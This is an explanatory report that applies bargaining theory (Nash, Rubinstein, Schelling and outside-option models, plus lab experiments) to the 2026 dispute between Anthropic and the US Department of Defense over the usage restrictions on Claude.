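# Bargaining power of a pivotal AI supplier facing a state buyer

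## Who is bargaining over what, and what is bargaining power?

Governments buy their most capable artificial intelligence from a small number of private companies, some of which forbid certain uses of their products. Conflict arises when a government wants a forbidden use and cannot easily get an equally good model elsewhere. Economists have concepts for negotiations like this, in which buyer and seller need each other and neither can simply turn to the open market. The main case here is the 2026 conflict between Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which now also uses the name Department of War. This report examines which side could get the other to change its position, and leaves aside which side should have prevailed.

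### What the state buys and what the developer forbids

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. A state buyer is a government or government agency that is a customer for those models. It normally buys access to a model and engineering help to adapt the model to its own work. In a typical example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each to build "agentic" workflows, which are software in which a model carries out multi-step tasks (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025).

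State buyers often get access to AI models through an intermediary. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a partnership with Palantir and Amazon brought Anthropic's models into classified government work starting in late 2024. The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Claude runs on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, separately from Anthropic's own Pentagon agreement. The route affects bargaining because a developer with a direct contract has different rights from one whose model is part of another company's platform.

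The developer has little control over a model once it is installed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and it cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. It also cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The main thing a developer can withhold is therefore the next model. That model still has some value to the Pentagon, whose current strategy requires new models within 30 days of their public release.

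A usage restriction is a term by which the developer forbids certain uses of its model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, the court found, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Both prohibitions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

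The Department of War (2026) adopted the opposite rule in its AI strategy, a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free from policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. An "any lawful use" term lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own policy forbids it.

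They also conflict where the law is unclear. Under an "any lawful use" term, the government decides what is lawful, at least at first. Tillipman notes that a contractor who disagrees usually has to challenge the decision afterwards, and that a resolution may come months or years after the contested use. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement of February 2026 addressed surveillance and autonomous weapons too, but by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which leaves the interpretation with the government. Two contracts that name the same forbidden act can therefore differ a good deal in what they forbid in practice.

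Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth objected that no vendor should hold a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, raised the same worry, arguing that a military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

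### The Anthropic dispute in outline

Anthropic received its two-year Pentagon agreement in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all usage restrictions as part of a wider deployment of Claude, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. On the 27th President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth also announced a supply-chain-risk designation that day. This is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it excludes the supplier's products from specified government work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.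 By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to *Federal Government and Anthropic* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models and lifted them within three weeks. A district court struck down one version of the designation on 27 August, but an appeals court upheld another, made under a different statute, on 25 September. Between the two rulings, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly completed its migration away from Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20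 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

### What bargaining power is

Bargaining power is the ability to move the agreed terms towards one's own preference. If a developer refuses a term and loses the contract, and the state then signs the same term with a competitor, the developer has shown that it can do without the contract but not that it has bargaining power, because the state's terms did not change.

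Market share is a poor guide to bargaining power. The July 2025 awards had the same ceiling for all four developers, yet Claude was for a long time the only large language model authorized for classified projects, according to Understanding AI. xAI's Grok received its authorization only days before the February deadline. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) was still quoting Anthropic's statement that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic's bargaining power depended on Claude's position in classified work, which a new entrant could change in a week, at least formally.

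Technical importance is also an unreliable guide to bargaining power. Brakes are essential to a car, but a shop selling brake pads has little power over a driver who can buy them from five other shops. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Those statements could both be true, but if the other vendors were nearly as good, Claude's capabilities gave Anthropic very little bargaining power.

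Being in the right is also different from having bargaining power. A tenant may win a case against a landlord and still not get the lease renewed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but noted in the same order that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a model is worth 100 to the state and costs the developer 20 to supply. The surplus, meaning what both sides together gain from a deal compared with having no deal, is 80. Any price between 20 and 100 leaves both better off, just as a used bicycle can change hands at any price between what the owner would take and what the buyer would pay. (The figures are invented, and the later worked examples build on them.)

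How the two sides split a surplus depends partly on each side's disagreement point and outside option, which people often confuse. The disagreement point is what a side gets while no agreement is in force. The outside option is what it gets if it leaves the negotiation for good and takes its best alternative. In a strike, the workers' disagreement point is strike pay, the employer's is an idle factory, and the workers' outside option is a job somewhere else. For a state buyer, the disagreement point might be continuing to use an ageing model it has already installed, and the outside option might be a contract with another developer.

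A bilateral monopoly is a market with one seller and one buyer. For example, a farmer whose only way to the road crosses a neighbour's field can buy a right of way only from that neighbour, who has no other buyer for it. A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, or with one buyer large enough to influence the terms. If a hundred farms have only one dairy within driving distance, each farm can produce as much milk as it likes, but the dairy has a large influence on the price.

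A pivotal supplier is one whose withdrawal leaves the buyer clearly worse off, because no other supplier can fully replace it in time. Whether a supplier is pivotal therefore depends largely on how long the buyer has to find a replacement. For example, a caterer is pivotal if they cancel the day before a wedding, but not if they cancel a year ahead.

Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made investments that lose value if the relationship ends. A builder who has torn out a family's kitchen can ask for more money than before the work began. The family could hire someone else, but it would face a switching cost: weeks without a kitchen and a second builder's fee for working out what the first one did. For a state, the switching cost is the money, time and performance it loses when it replaces one model with another. A customer can also hold up a supplier that has built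 something only that customer wants.

### Where the AI case departs from the textbook

Anthropic had many other customers, unlike the seller in a textbook bilateral monopoly, who has only one possible buyer. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The Congressional Research Service compares the agreement with the company's run-rate revenue, an annual figure projected from current sales, which was $14 billion in February 2026 and passed $47 billion in May. The contract was therefore worth at most about 0.7% of revenue at the time of the refusal and about 0.2% three months later. The Pentagon is nearly the only buyer of classified American military work, but it is one of very many customers for AI models in general. A true bilateral monopoly existed, if anywhere, on the classified networks before other developers gained access.

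Anthropic had more than $200 million at stake, because this buyer also makes and enforces the law. The most an ordinary customer can threaten is to stop buying. The US government can end contracts for its own convenience, and during the dispute it also threatened to compel supply under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Through the designation, it could also affect Anthropic's business with other firms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The government could therefore push Anthropic's disagreement point below what the company would have earned had it never dealt with the government.

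The largest departure is in what the two sides bargain over. A price divides the surplus without changing its size, apart from the effort spent haggling, but a usage restriction does change its size. Suppose a restriction lowers the value of the model worth 100 by 5, because the state has no present plans for the forbidden use, and that giving up the restriction would leave the developer worse off by 30, through lost staff, damaged reputation and its own objection to the use. With the restriction, the surplus is 95 minus 20, or 75. Without it, the surplus is 100 minus 20 minus 30, or 50. Two sides that cared only about the total would keep the restriction and settle the rest through the price. If the restriction instead lowered the model's value to the state by 40, the surplus with it would be only 40, and the state could afford to pay the developer to give it up.

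In the Anthropic case, the smaller loss from conceding looks closer to the truth if one counts only current operations. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model within an autonomous weapon, and Understanding AI noted at the time that Anthropic was not objecting to any existing military use. But the Pentagon also cared about future uses and who would decide on them, and it wanted the same clause in every AI contract. An exception for one developer could become a precedent for the rest, so the loss from conceding is hard to judge from a single deal.

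Payment does not easily settle such a dispute either. Anthropic maintained that dropping its essential limits would erode its founding purpose, and Hegseth declared that the department's position would never waver. Such positions can be sincere, tactical or both, and it is hard to tell from outside. The wording can shift more easily. After public criticism, OpenAI amended its agreement to say that its system would not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman points out that this word may leave room for surveillance that arises as a by-product of a broader task. Negotiators can concede on price a dollar at a time, but they concede on uses through definitions, qualifiers and the choice of who interprets them. The developer can then check that it has been paid, but may be unable to check whether the buyer keeps to the agreed uses. Anthropic could not see what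 the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

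## How do a single seller and a single buyer divide the gains from a deal?

Edgeworth argued in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that when two parties can deal only with each other, their self-interest does not determine which price they will settle on within the range both would accept, such as 20 to 100 in the running example. John Nash and Ariel Rubinstein later found different ways to narrow that range to a single price.

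### Edgeworth's range

Edgeworth's example was Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. The two have to agree on a wage and an amount of labour, and many of the contracts they might try first could be changed to benefit both. Once they have made all such improvements, any further change helps one at the other's expense. Many contracts meet this condition, ranging from one where Friday gains nothing and would as soon work alone to one where Crusoe gains nothing. Edgeworth concluded that "contract without competition is indeterminate", and he showed that the range of possible contracts shrinks as more buyers and sellers join.

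Crusoe and Friday might also bargain over how Friday does the work. Edgeworth found that this changes little, because there is still a line of contracts along which their interests are opposed. An AI contract with a usage restriction has the same structure. Both sides benefit from choosing the terms of use that make the surplus largest, and they then disagree about the price. Edgeworth thought the characteristic evil of such bargains was deadlock, because both parties want to settle but have no way to tell on which terms.

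### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, picked out one point in the range by listing conditions a solution should meet. He measured each side's gain from its disagreement point. The outcome should be efficient, meaning that no other available deal would give both sides more. If the two positions are symmetrical, the gains should be equal. The outcome should not change if deals the parties would not have chosen are ruled out, or if either side's satisfaction is measured in different units.

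Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. At a price p in the running example, the state gains 100 − p and the developer gains p − 20, so the product is (100 − p)(p − 20). At a price of 50 this is 50 × 30 = 1,500, and at 80 it is 20 × 60 = 1,200. It peaks at a price of 60, where it is 40 × 40 = 1,600. So with no alternatives, the price is 60 and each side gains 40. When both sides can measure what they want in money and pay each other freely, the rule simplifies to making the total gain as large as possible and splitting it equally.

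The equal split depends on strong assumptions. Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which is false if the buyer can punish the seller by law.

### Patience

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a procedure in which two sides take turns proposing a division of the surplus, and each refusal causes a delay. The proposer has to offer the other side only as much as that side could get by refusing and waiting for its own turn.

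Suppose each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal by 10% for the state and by 5% for the developer. Let x be the developer's share of the surplus when the developer proposes, and y the state's share when the state proposes. The developer must offer the state as much as waiting one round would be worth to it, so 1 − x = 0.90y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = 0.95x, which gives x ≈ 0.69 and y ≈ 0.34. Out of the surplus of 80, the developer gets about 55 if it proposes first and about 52 if the state does, so the price is about 75 or 72. The order of proposals therefore matters much less than the difference in patience. If both sides are equally patient and the rounds are short, the division approaches Nash's equal split.

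Small differences can matter even more when delay costs a fixed sum per round. Rubinstein showed that if the side making the first offer has the lower cost per round, it gets the entire surplus.

The war against Iran probably put little pressure on the Pentagon to settle quickly with Anthropic, because the military already had a working model. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the US military was using Anthropic's technology as the war widened. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that President Trump announced airstrikes less than a day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about the company's Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it argued with Anthropic. According to *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), Anthropic also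 told Axios that its two restrictions did not relate to current operations. If that was right, each further week of talks did the Pentagon very little harm. The war would have helped Anthropic much more if the Pentagon had still been waiting for the model.

Anthropic could also wait for the contract money, which was a very small part of its revenue. Its run rate had reached about $19 billion by early March, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). But some investors wanted the public quarrel with the administration to end quickly, whatever happened to the contract, because they worried it would scare customers away. Business customers provided about 80% of revenue, and future share sales depended on that business growing. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that other investors held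 opposite views. It is therefore hard to assign Anthropic the single level of patience that Rubinstein's model requires.

### Adding a usage restriction

Now suppose that unrestricted use would leave the developer worse off by 15, raising its cost of supplying an unrestricted model from 20 to 35. The table shows Nash's equal split for contracts with and without a restriction.

| Contract | Worth to the state | Cost to the developer | Surplus | Price | Gain to each side |
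| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side cares about the restriction | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Restriction that costs the state 10 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 55 | 35 |
| Restriction that costs the state 20 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| No restriction, which costs the developer 15 | 100 | 35 | 65 | 67.5 | 32.5 |

If the restriction costs the state 10, the two sides keep it, because the surplus is 70 with it and 65 without it. The price falls from 60 to 55, so the developer bears half of the state's loss. If the restriction costs the state 20, the surplus with it is only 60, so the two sides drop it. The price rises to 67.5, which is 17.5 more than the 50 the state would have paid with the restriction in place. This covers the developer's loss of 15 and leaves it 2.5 better off.

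Bargaining power does not affect the restriction in either case. If the restriction costs the state 10 and the developer is patient enough to get three-quarters of the surplus of 70, the price is 72.5. If the developer gets only a quarter, the price is 37.5. The restriction stays at both prices because removing it would reduce the surplus by 5. So when money can move freely, bargaining power affects the price, and the restriction depends on which outcome gives the larger total surplus. Whether a developer keeps its restriction therefore doesn't show how much bargaining power it has, since it may keep the restriction with very little power or be well paid to give it up.

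### When money cannot settle the matter

Nash's paper also contains an example without money, in which Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a ball even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. He does so because he gains more from the rest of the exchange than Jack does and has nothing better to offer in return. Bill ends up 12 better off and Jack 5. If the same numbers were dollars and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5 instead, and each would gain $9.

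The same thing can happen to a usage restriction. Suppose procurement rules cap the price at 40 and the restriction costs the state 20. With the restriction, the state gains 40 and the developer 20, and the product is 800. Without it, the state gains 60 and the developer 5, and the product is 300. Under Nash's rule the two sides keep the restriction, although dropping it would raise the total gain from 60 to 65. The state would pay more to have it dropped, but the cap forbids that. The opposite can happen when the price is fixed high. At 80, the two sides would drop a restriction that costs the state only 10, because the developer already gets most of the surplus. When the price can't move, the side that does badly on price tends to do better on the terms of use.

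The Pentagon agreement had some of this rigidity. Its ceiling was the same as for the other three developers, and the Pentagon called the agreement a "fixed amount" award in an announcement reproduced by the contract database HigherGov. But Anthropic described the deal as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, and Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that such agreements are exempt from some of the regulations that govern traditional contracts. The two sides could presumably have signed a further agreement at a higher price. In Axios's account of months of talks, however, neither side offers or asks for money in exchange for the restrictions.

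One explanation is that the restrictions were not for sale. Nash's theory assumes that preferences are continuous, meaning that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a billion dollars, B is the present contract and C is helping with mass surveillance. A developer with an absolute principle against C does not fit the assumption, because it would turn down the gamble however small the chance of C. No payment would then persuade the developer to drop the restriction, so the only possible deals are those that include it.

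Anthropic's two restrictions may not have been equally firm. Amodei objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so a more reliable model might have changed his answer, but a higher price would not have. The surveillance restriction was harder to relax this way, because a more capable model would also be better at surveillance.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed to another obstacle. Compensation is sometimes possible in principle, but outsiders such as stockholders would misunderstand the reason for it. A developer that accepted an extra $50 million to drop a limit on surveillance would struggle to explain the payment to its staff, even if the sum fully covered its losses.

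### What each side does not know

In Nash's model, bargainers know each other's preferences, but real bargainers have a reason to hide theirs. Edgeworth expected more dissimulation between two isolated bargainers than in an open market, and the running example shows why. If the restriction costs the state 20 and is worth only 5 to the developer, honest bargainers drop it at a price of 62.5, and each gains 37.5. A developer that claims the restriction is worth 15 gets a price of 67.5 and gains 42.5. But if it claims 25, the state concludes that buying out the restriction isn't worth the money. The restriction then stays, the price is 50, and each side gains only 30. Exaggerating helps the developer only if its claim stays below 20, and it doesn't know that limit because it doesn't know what the restriction costs the state.

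Private information can also prevent a deal. Suppose the developer can make a single final offer, and thinks there is a three-in-four chance that its model is worth 100 to the state and a one-in-four chance that it is worth only 50. Asking for just under 100 brings an expected gain of about 60, and asking for just under 50 brings a certain gain of 30, so the developer asks for the higher price. In one case out of four the state walks away, and the two sides lose a deal that would have produced a surplus of 30, even though neither made a mistake given what it knew.

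Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) extended Nash's solution to bargainers with private information. The solution is limited to arrangements in which neither side can gain by misstating what it knows. To meet this requirement, the parties may often have to accept some risk of losing a good deal.

In the Anthropic dispute, neither side could easily judge how much the restrictions burdened the other. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that as far as the company knew, the two restrictions had not held back military adoption of its models. But the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A senior administration official told Axios that there was a large grey area around both restrictions, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or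 if Claude might unexpectedly block one. On that view, the restrictions were a burden even if they never blocked a use, because commanders could not be sure in advance that they wouldn't.

The official's main example was the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military used Claude through Palantir. According to the official, an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir about the operation in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this. Whoever was right, the Pentagon seems to have treated the episode as evidence of how Anthropic would behave in future operations.

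The same official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. Buyers do not normally say this about a supplier they are threatening to drop. The concession may have encouraged Anthropic to hold out, although Anthropic probably already had a fair idea of its competitors' position.

### Red lines as commitments

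Schelling argued that bargaining power often comes from the ability to bind oneself. His example was a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. Declaring $16,000 to be the limit achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would pay more. But the buyer can make an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more in total than the house is worth to them. If the seller knows about the bet and has made no similar commitment, the seller's best choice is to accept $16,000.

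A red line, meaning a use that a developer publicly refuses to allow on any terms, can work the same way. Suppose the price is fixed at 60, and the restriction again reduces the state's gain by 20 and raises the developer's by 15. The state then gains 20 and the developer 40 with the restriction, compared with 40 and 25 without it. Both would rather accept the other's terms than have no deal, so each should give way if it is certain the other won't. If the developer can make its refusal irreversible before the state does the same, the restriction stays.

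If the price were not fixed, the two sides would drop this restriction at a price of 67.5 and gain 32.5 each. If the developer had made the restriction impossible to drop, the price would be 50 and the developer would gain only 30. A red line is therefore a poor way to get more money, and it makes most sense for a developer that does not expect money to make up for the forbidden use.

Schelling's essay suggests that such a commitment is credible only if the other side can see it and giving way would leave the negotiator much worse off. A principle is usually more convincing than a number, because a negotiator who insists on $2.07 could just as easily insist on $2.02. Credibility also depends on who could release the negotiator from the commitment. The seller of the house might pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, but this becomes impractical if the buyer has made bets with many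 people.

Amodei's refusal met these tests well. He refused publicly, on a question of principle, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience". Reuters reported that some investors thought he could no longer be seen to capitulate without alienating a core group of employees and the consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Axios had already described unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could not buy the consent of thousands of employees and customers to a concession. The refusal also became harder to reverse after he made it, because by the following Monday Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store.

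This holds whether or not Amodei was being tactical. Schelling observed that a shrewd negotiator may struggle to look as obstinate as someone who really is, so a sincere conviction can be the best commitment.

Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule committed the Pentagon to a position too, and the Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time. Schelling thought that a side gains an advantage when it can show that a concession would hurt it in other negotiations. The administration official told Axios that one of the three companies had already agreed to the standard and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. But Hegseth had written the rule himself and could amend it, which weakened the commitment. Schelling describes a stronger commitment, in which a law binds a government's negotiators and the legislature will not meet in time to change it.

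### Two incompatible commitments

Schelling also described how this tactic goes wrong. Two people bargain by letter, and each posts a binding final offer before receiving the other's. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred one.

With the price fixed at 60, the developer can give way and gain 25 or hold out for 40. Holding out is worth the risk if it thinks the chance that the state will give way is above 62.5%. The state can give way and gain 20 or hold out for 40, so for it the chance that the developer will give way only has to be above 50%. Both can hold such beliefs at once, though they can't both turn out to be right. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models the risk of breakdown. In the model, each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always makes breakdown more likely. The more risk-averse side gets the smaller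 share.

The events of late February fit Schelling's account quite well. The Pentagon made what it called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*) and set a public deadline. In theory, a truly final offer is very powerful, because the developer in the running example should accept any price above its costs if it believes it will never get another offer. But Anthropic had publicly committed itself to the opposite position, and by then either side would have been humiliated by conceding.

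Vague wording can sometimes rescue such a negotiation by letting a side reinterpret its commitment and give way without appearing to, which Schelling called casuistry. The Pentagon sent new contract language. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026), Anthropic replied that it was not walking away but that the language made "virtually no progress" on surveillance. OpenAI found wording it could accept, and Connie LaRossa, one of its policy staff, said a few days later that OpenAI's red lines had been the same as Anthropic's. If so, the two companies differed mainly in how much protection they required from the wording. Anthropic had less room to accept an ambiguous clause because its staff and customers were watching for one.

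Reuters reported on 4 March that the two sides were still in some contact after the deadline. Dutta (2024), who turned Schelling's theory into a formal model, found that bargainers either agree at once or make incompatible demands, wait, and then concede at a cost. In that model someone eventually has to give way, because neither side has anyone else to deal with. The Pentagon did have someone else, and it announced no concession to Anthropic before OpenAI announced its own agreement.

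## When does an alternative supplier change the terms?

Suppose a second developer now offers the state a weaker model that would give the state a net gain of 30. The first developer's deal, at a price of 60, gives the state a net gain of 40. Economists have two methods of predicting whether the second offer lowers the first developer's price, and the two methods give different answers.

### Two ways to count an alternative

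One way is to treat the alternative as the state's disagreement point and apply Nash's solution, as economists commonly did when they modelled wage negotiations. The two sides then share only what their deal adds to the 30 the state could get elsewhere, which is 80 − 30 = 50. Each side gets 25, so the state ends up with 30 + 25 = 55 and the price is 45. This rule is known as splitting the difference.

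The other way is the outside-option principle, which economists usually trace to *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986). An alternative matters only if it beats what a side would get anyway. The state already expects 40, so it wouldn't leave for 30. The first developer knows this and keeps its price at 60. An employee who earns $60,000 has the same problem when using a $50,000 job offer to ask for a raise.

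If the alternative is worth 65, the state would rather switch than accept 40. The first developer then has to cut its price to 35 to match the alternative. It has no reason to go lower, because the state has no better option. If the two sides instead split the difference, the state would also get half of the remaining 15, and the price would be 27.5.

| State's gain from the alternative | Price under the outside-option principle | Price when splitting the difference | Developer's lead over the next supplier |
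| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 30 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| 65 | 35 | 27.5 | 15 |

The principle depends on the order of moves. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out a version in which a side can leave only after refusing an offer. The developer therefore has to offer the state as much as the state could get by waiting for its own turn to make an offer or by leaving, whichever is more. With short rounds and equal patience, waiting is worth about 40 to the state, so a chance to leave for 30 adds nothing.

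This order also gives the developer a last chance to keep its customer. The same chapter describes a variant in which a side can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in a quick deal by telephone. In theory, this variant has several possible outcomes, including some in which the threat to leave works and others in which the developer rightly ignores it. The Pentagon's final offer in February 2026, with its public deadline, resembled this variant more than a patient exchange of offers. Even a mediocre alternative might have helped the Pentagon if Anthropic had believed the threat.

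Splitting the difference is more accurate in two other situations. One is when an event outside the negotiators' control may end the talks and send both sides to their alternatives. If that risk worries them more than delay does, each side's alternative becomes its disagreement point. For the officials negotiating with Anthropic, an order from the president could have been such an event.

The other situation is when the state can use the second developer's model while still negotiating with the first. With a model worth 30, the state then loses less in each week without a deal, even though it would never choose that model over a deal worth 40. A state with several suppliers under contract is always in this position, so it can gain from having them even if none of the others is good enough to replace the best one.

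The developer also has to believe the alternative is as good as the state claims. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) analyses bargainers who can't check each other's alternatives. If one side announces that its alternative has improved, the other may ignore the claim. Under fairly broad conditions, no procedure that always reaches an efficient deal can reward a side for having a better private alternative. A signed contract with a competitor is much more credible than Hegseth's remark that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

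Anthropic's commercial revenue meant it could afford to refuse the Pentagon, but its other customers were not an outside option in this sense. Selling Claude to the Pentagon didn't stop the company from selling it to anyone else, unless it was short of computing capacity, so it would earn nearly all of that revenue with or without the Pentagon.

### What people do in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, compared the two rules in a laboratory bargaining game with alternating offers. They found that the outside-option principle predicted the results better than splitting the difference did.

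The results of later experiments were less clear. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, recruited 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens between their two farms, and they sold the eggs to the experimenters for real money. The farms could differ in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily production was taxed and how many hens the owner would get without an agreement.

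Equal earnings were the most common outcome. On average, the agreements came closest to the outside-option principle for two equally strong bargainers. Under this rule, both people earn the same unless one of them could do better without a deal, in which case that person gets exactly what they would have had. Nash's solution fit the agreements poorly. Some participants accepted equal earnings even when they would have made more by walking away, but this was rare when it meant giving up 62% or more of what they could have had.

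In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had pairs bargain over £10. If a pair failed to agree, each person received 15p for every word they had encoded beforehand. Under the split-the-difference rule, an extra £1 of this fallback pay should bring a person an extra 50p in the deal. In free-form bargaining, people gained less than that unless one of the pair had a fallback above £5, in which case the gain was about as large as the rule predicts.

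In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, fallbacks were never worth more than 45% of the total, and free-form bargainers responded about 60% as much as predicted. If that figure carried over to the running example, an alternative worth 30 would lower the price by about 9, from 60 to 51. That reduction is larger than the outside-option principle allows and smaller than splitting the difference would give. The exact number is unreliable, because students dividing £10 are strongly drawn to an equal split, while a ministry and a company can't easily see what an equal split would be.

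Alternatives can also make bargainers less stubborn. In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) had people bargain over a sum that shrank by 10% each round. In some sessions, the other side could be a robot that always demanded 70%. When nobody could leave, people often copied the robots, hoping that the other side would take them for one and give in. When either side could leave with a third of the sum, there was much less copying and less delay, because leaving paid more than the 30% left by a 70% demand.

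A developer that only pretends to have a red line also risks losing the state as a customer. The bluff works against a state with no alternative supplier, but a state with a good enough alternative will switch whether or not the developer is bluffing.

People in that experiment also left more often than theory predicts, and some gave up money rather than accept an unequal offer. As a result, the pairs did no better overall than when leaving was impossible. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Proulx and colleagues, 1995) reports a similar result from a game where one player could take a fixed payment and leave the other with nothing. Players commonly stayed when the payment was small but often left when it was larger, even though there was still money to share. So a good alternative can end a negotiation in which both sides still had something to gain.

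### The condition for a red line

Now suppose the developer will not drop its restriction at any price. The state has to choose between the restricted model and its alternative.

Let S be the surplus without the restriction, r the value the state loses because of the restriction, and a what the state would gain from its alternative. The best offer the developer can make without losing money is to sell at cost, which gives the state S − r. The state has a reason to stay only if S − r > a, or equivalently, S − a > r. Since S − a is the developer's lead over the next supplier, the restriction can hold only if that lead is greater than r.

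Suppose the restriction costs the state 20. If the alternative is worth 30, the developer's lead is 50 and the red line can hold, because the developer can offer the state up to 60 with the restriction in place. If the alternative is worth 65, the lead is only 15 and the red line fails, because the restricted model gives the state only 60 even when priced at cost. The outside-option principle and splitting the difference both give this result. They predict different prices for a deal, but the red line depends on whether any deal can beat the alternative.

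A developer that maintains a red line may still have to accept a lower price, and an alternative supplier can make the reduction larger. Without an alternative, a restriction that costs the state 20 lowers the price from 60 to 50, so the two sides share the cost. If the state has an alternative worth 50, the outside-option principle gives a price of 50 without the restriction and 30 with it, because the state must still get 50. The developer then bears the whole cost of its restriction.

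The developer must also be able to cut its price. If the price is fixed at 60, the state gets only 20 from the restricted model, so it will leave for an alternative worth 30.

A restriction is much easier to keep when all developers share it. If the other developer has the same restriction, and it again lowers the value to the state by 20, an alternative worth 65 falls to 45. The first developer can offer up to 60, so it can keep the restriction even though its lead is only 15. But each developer can improve its own offer by dropping the restriction. This is why Anthropic's refusal became harder to sustain when OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" language, with its own safeguards attached.

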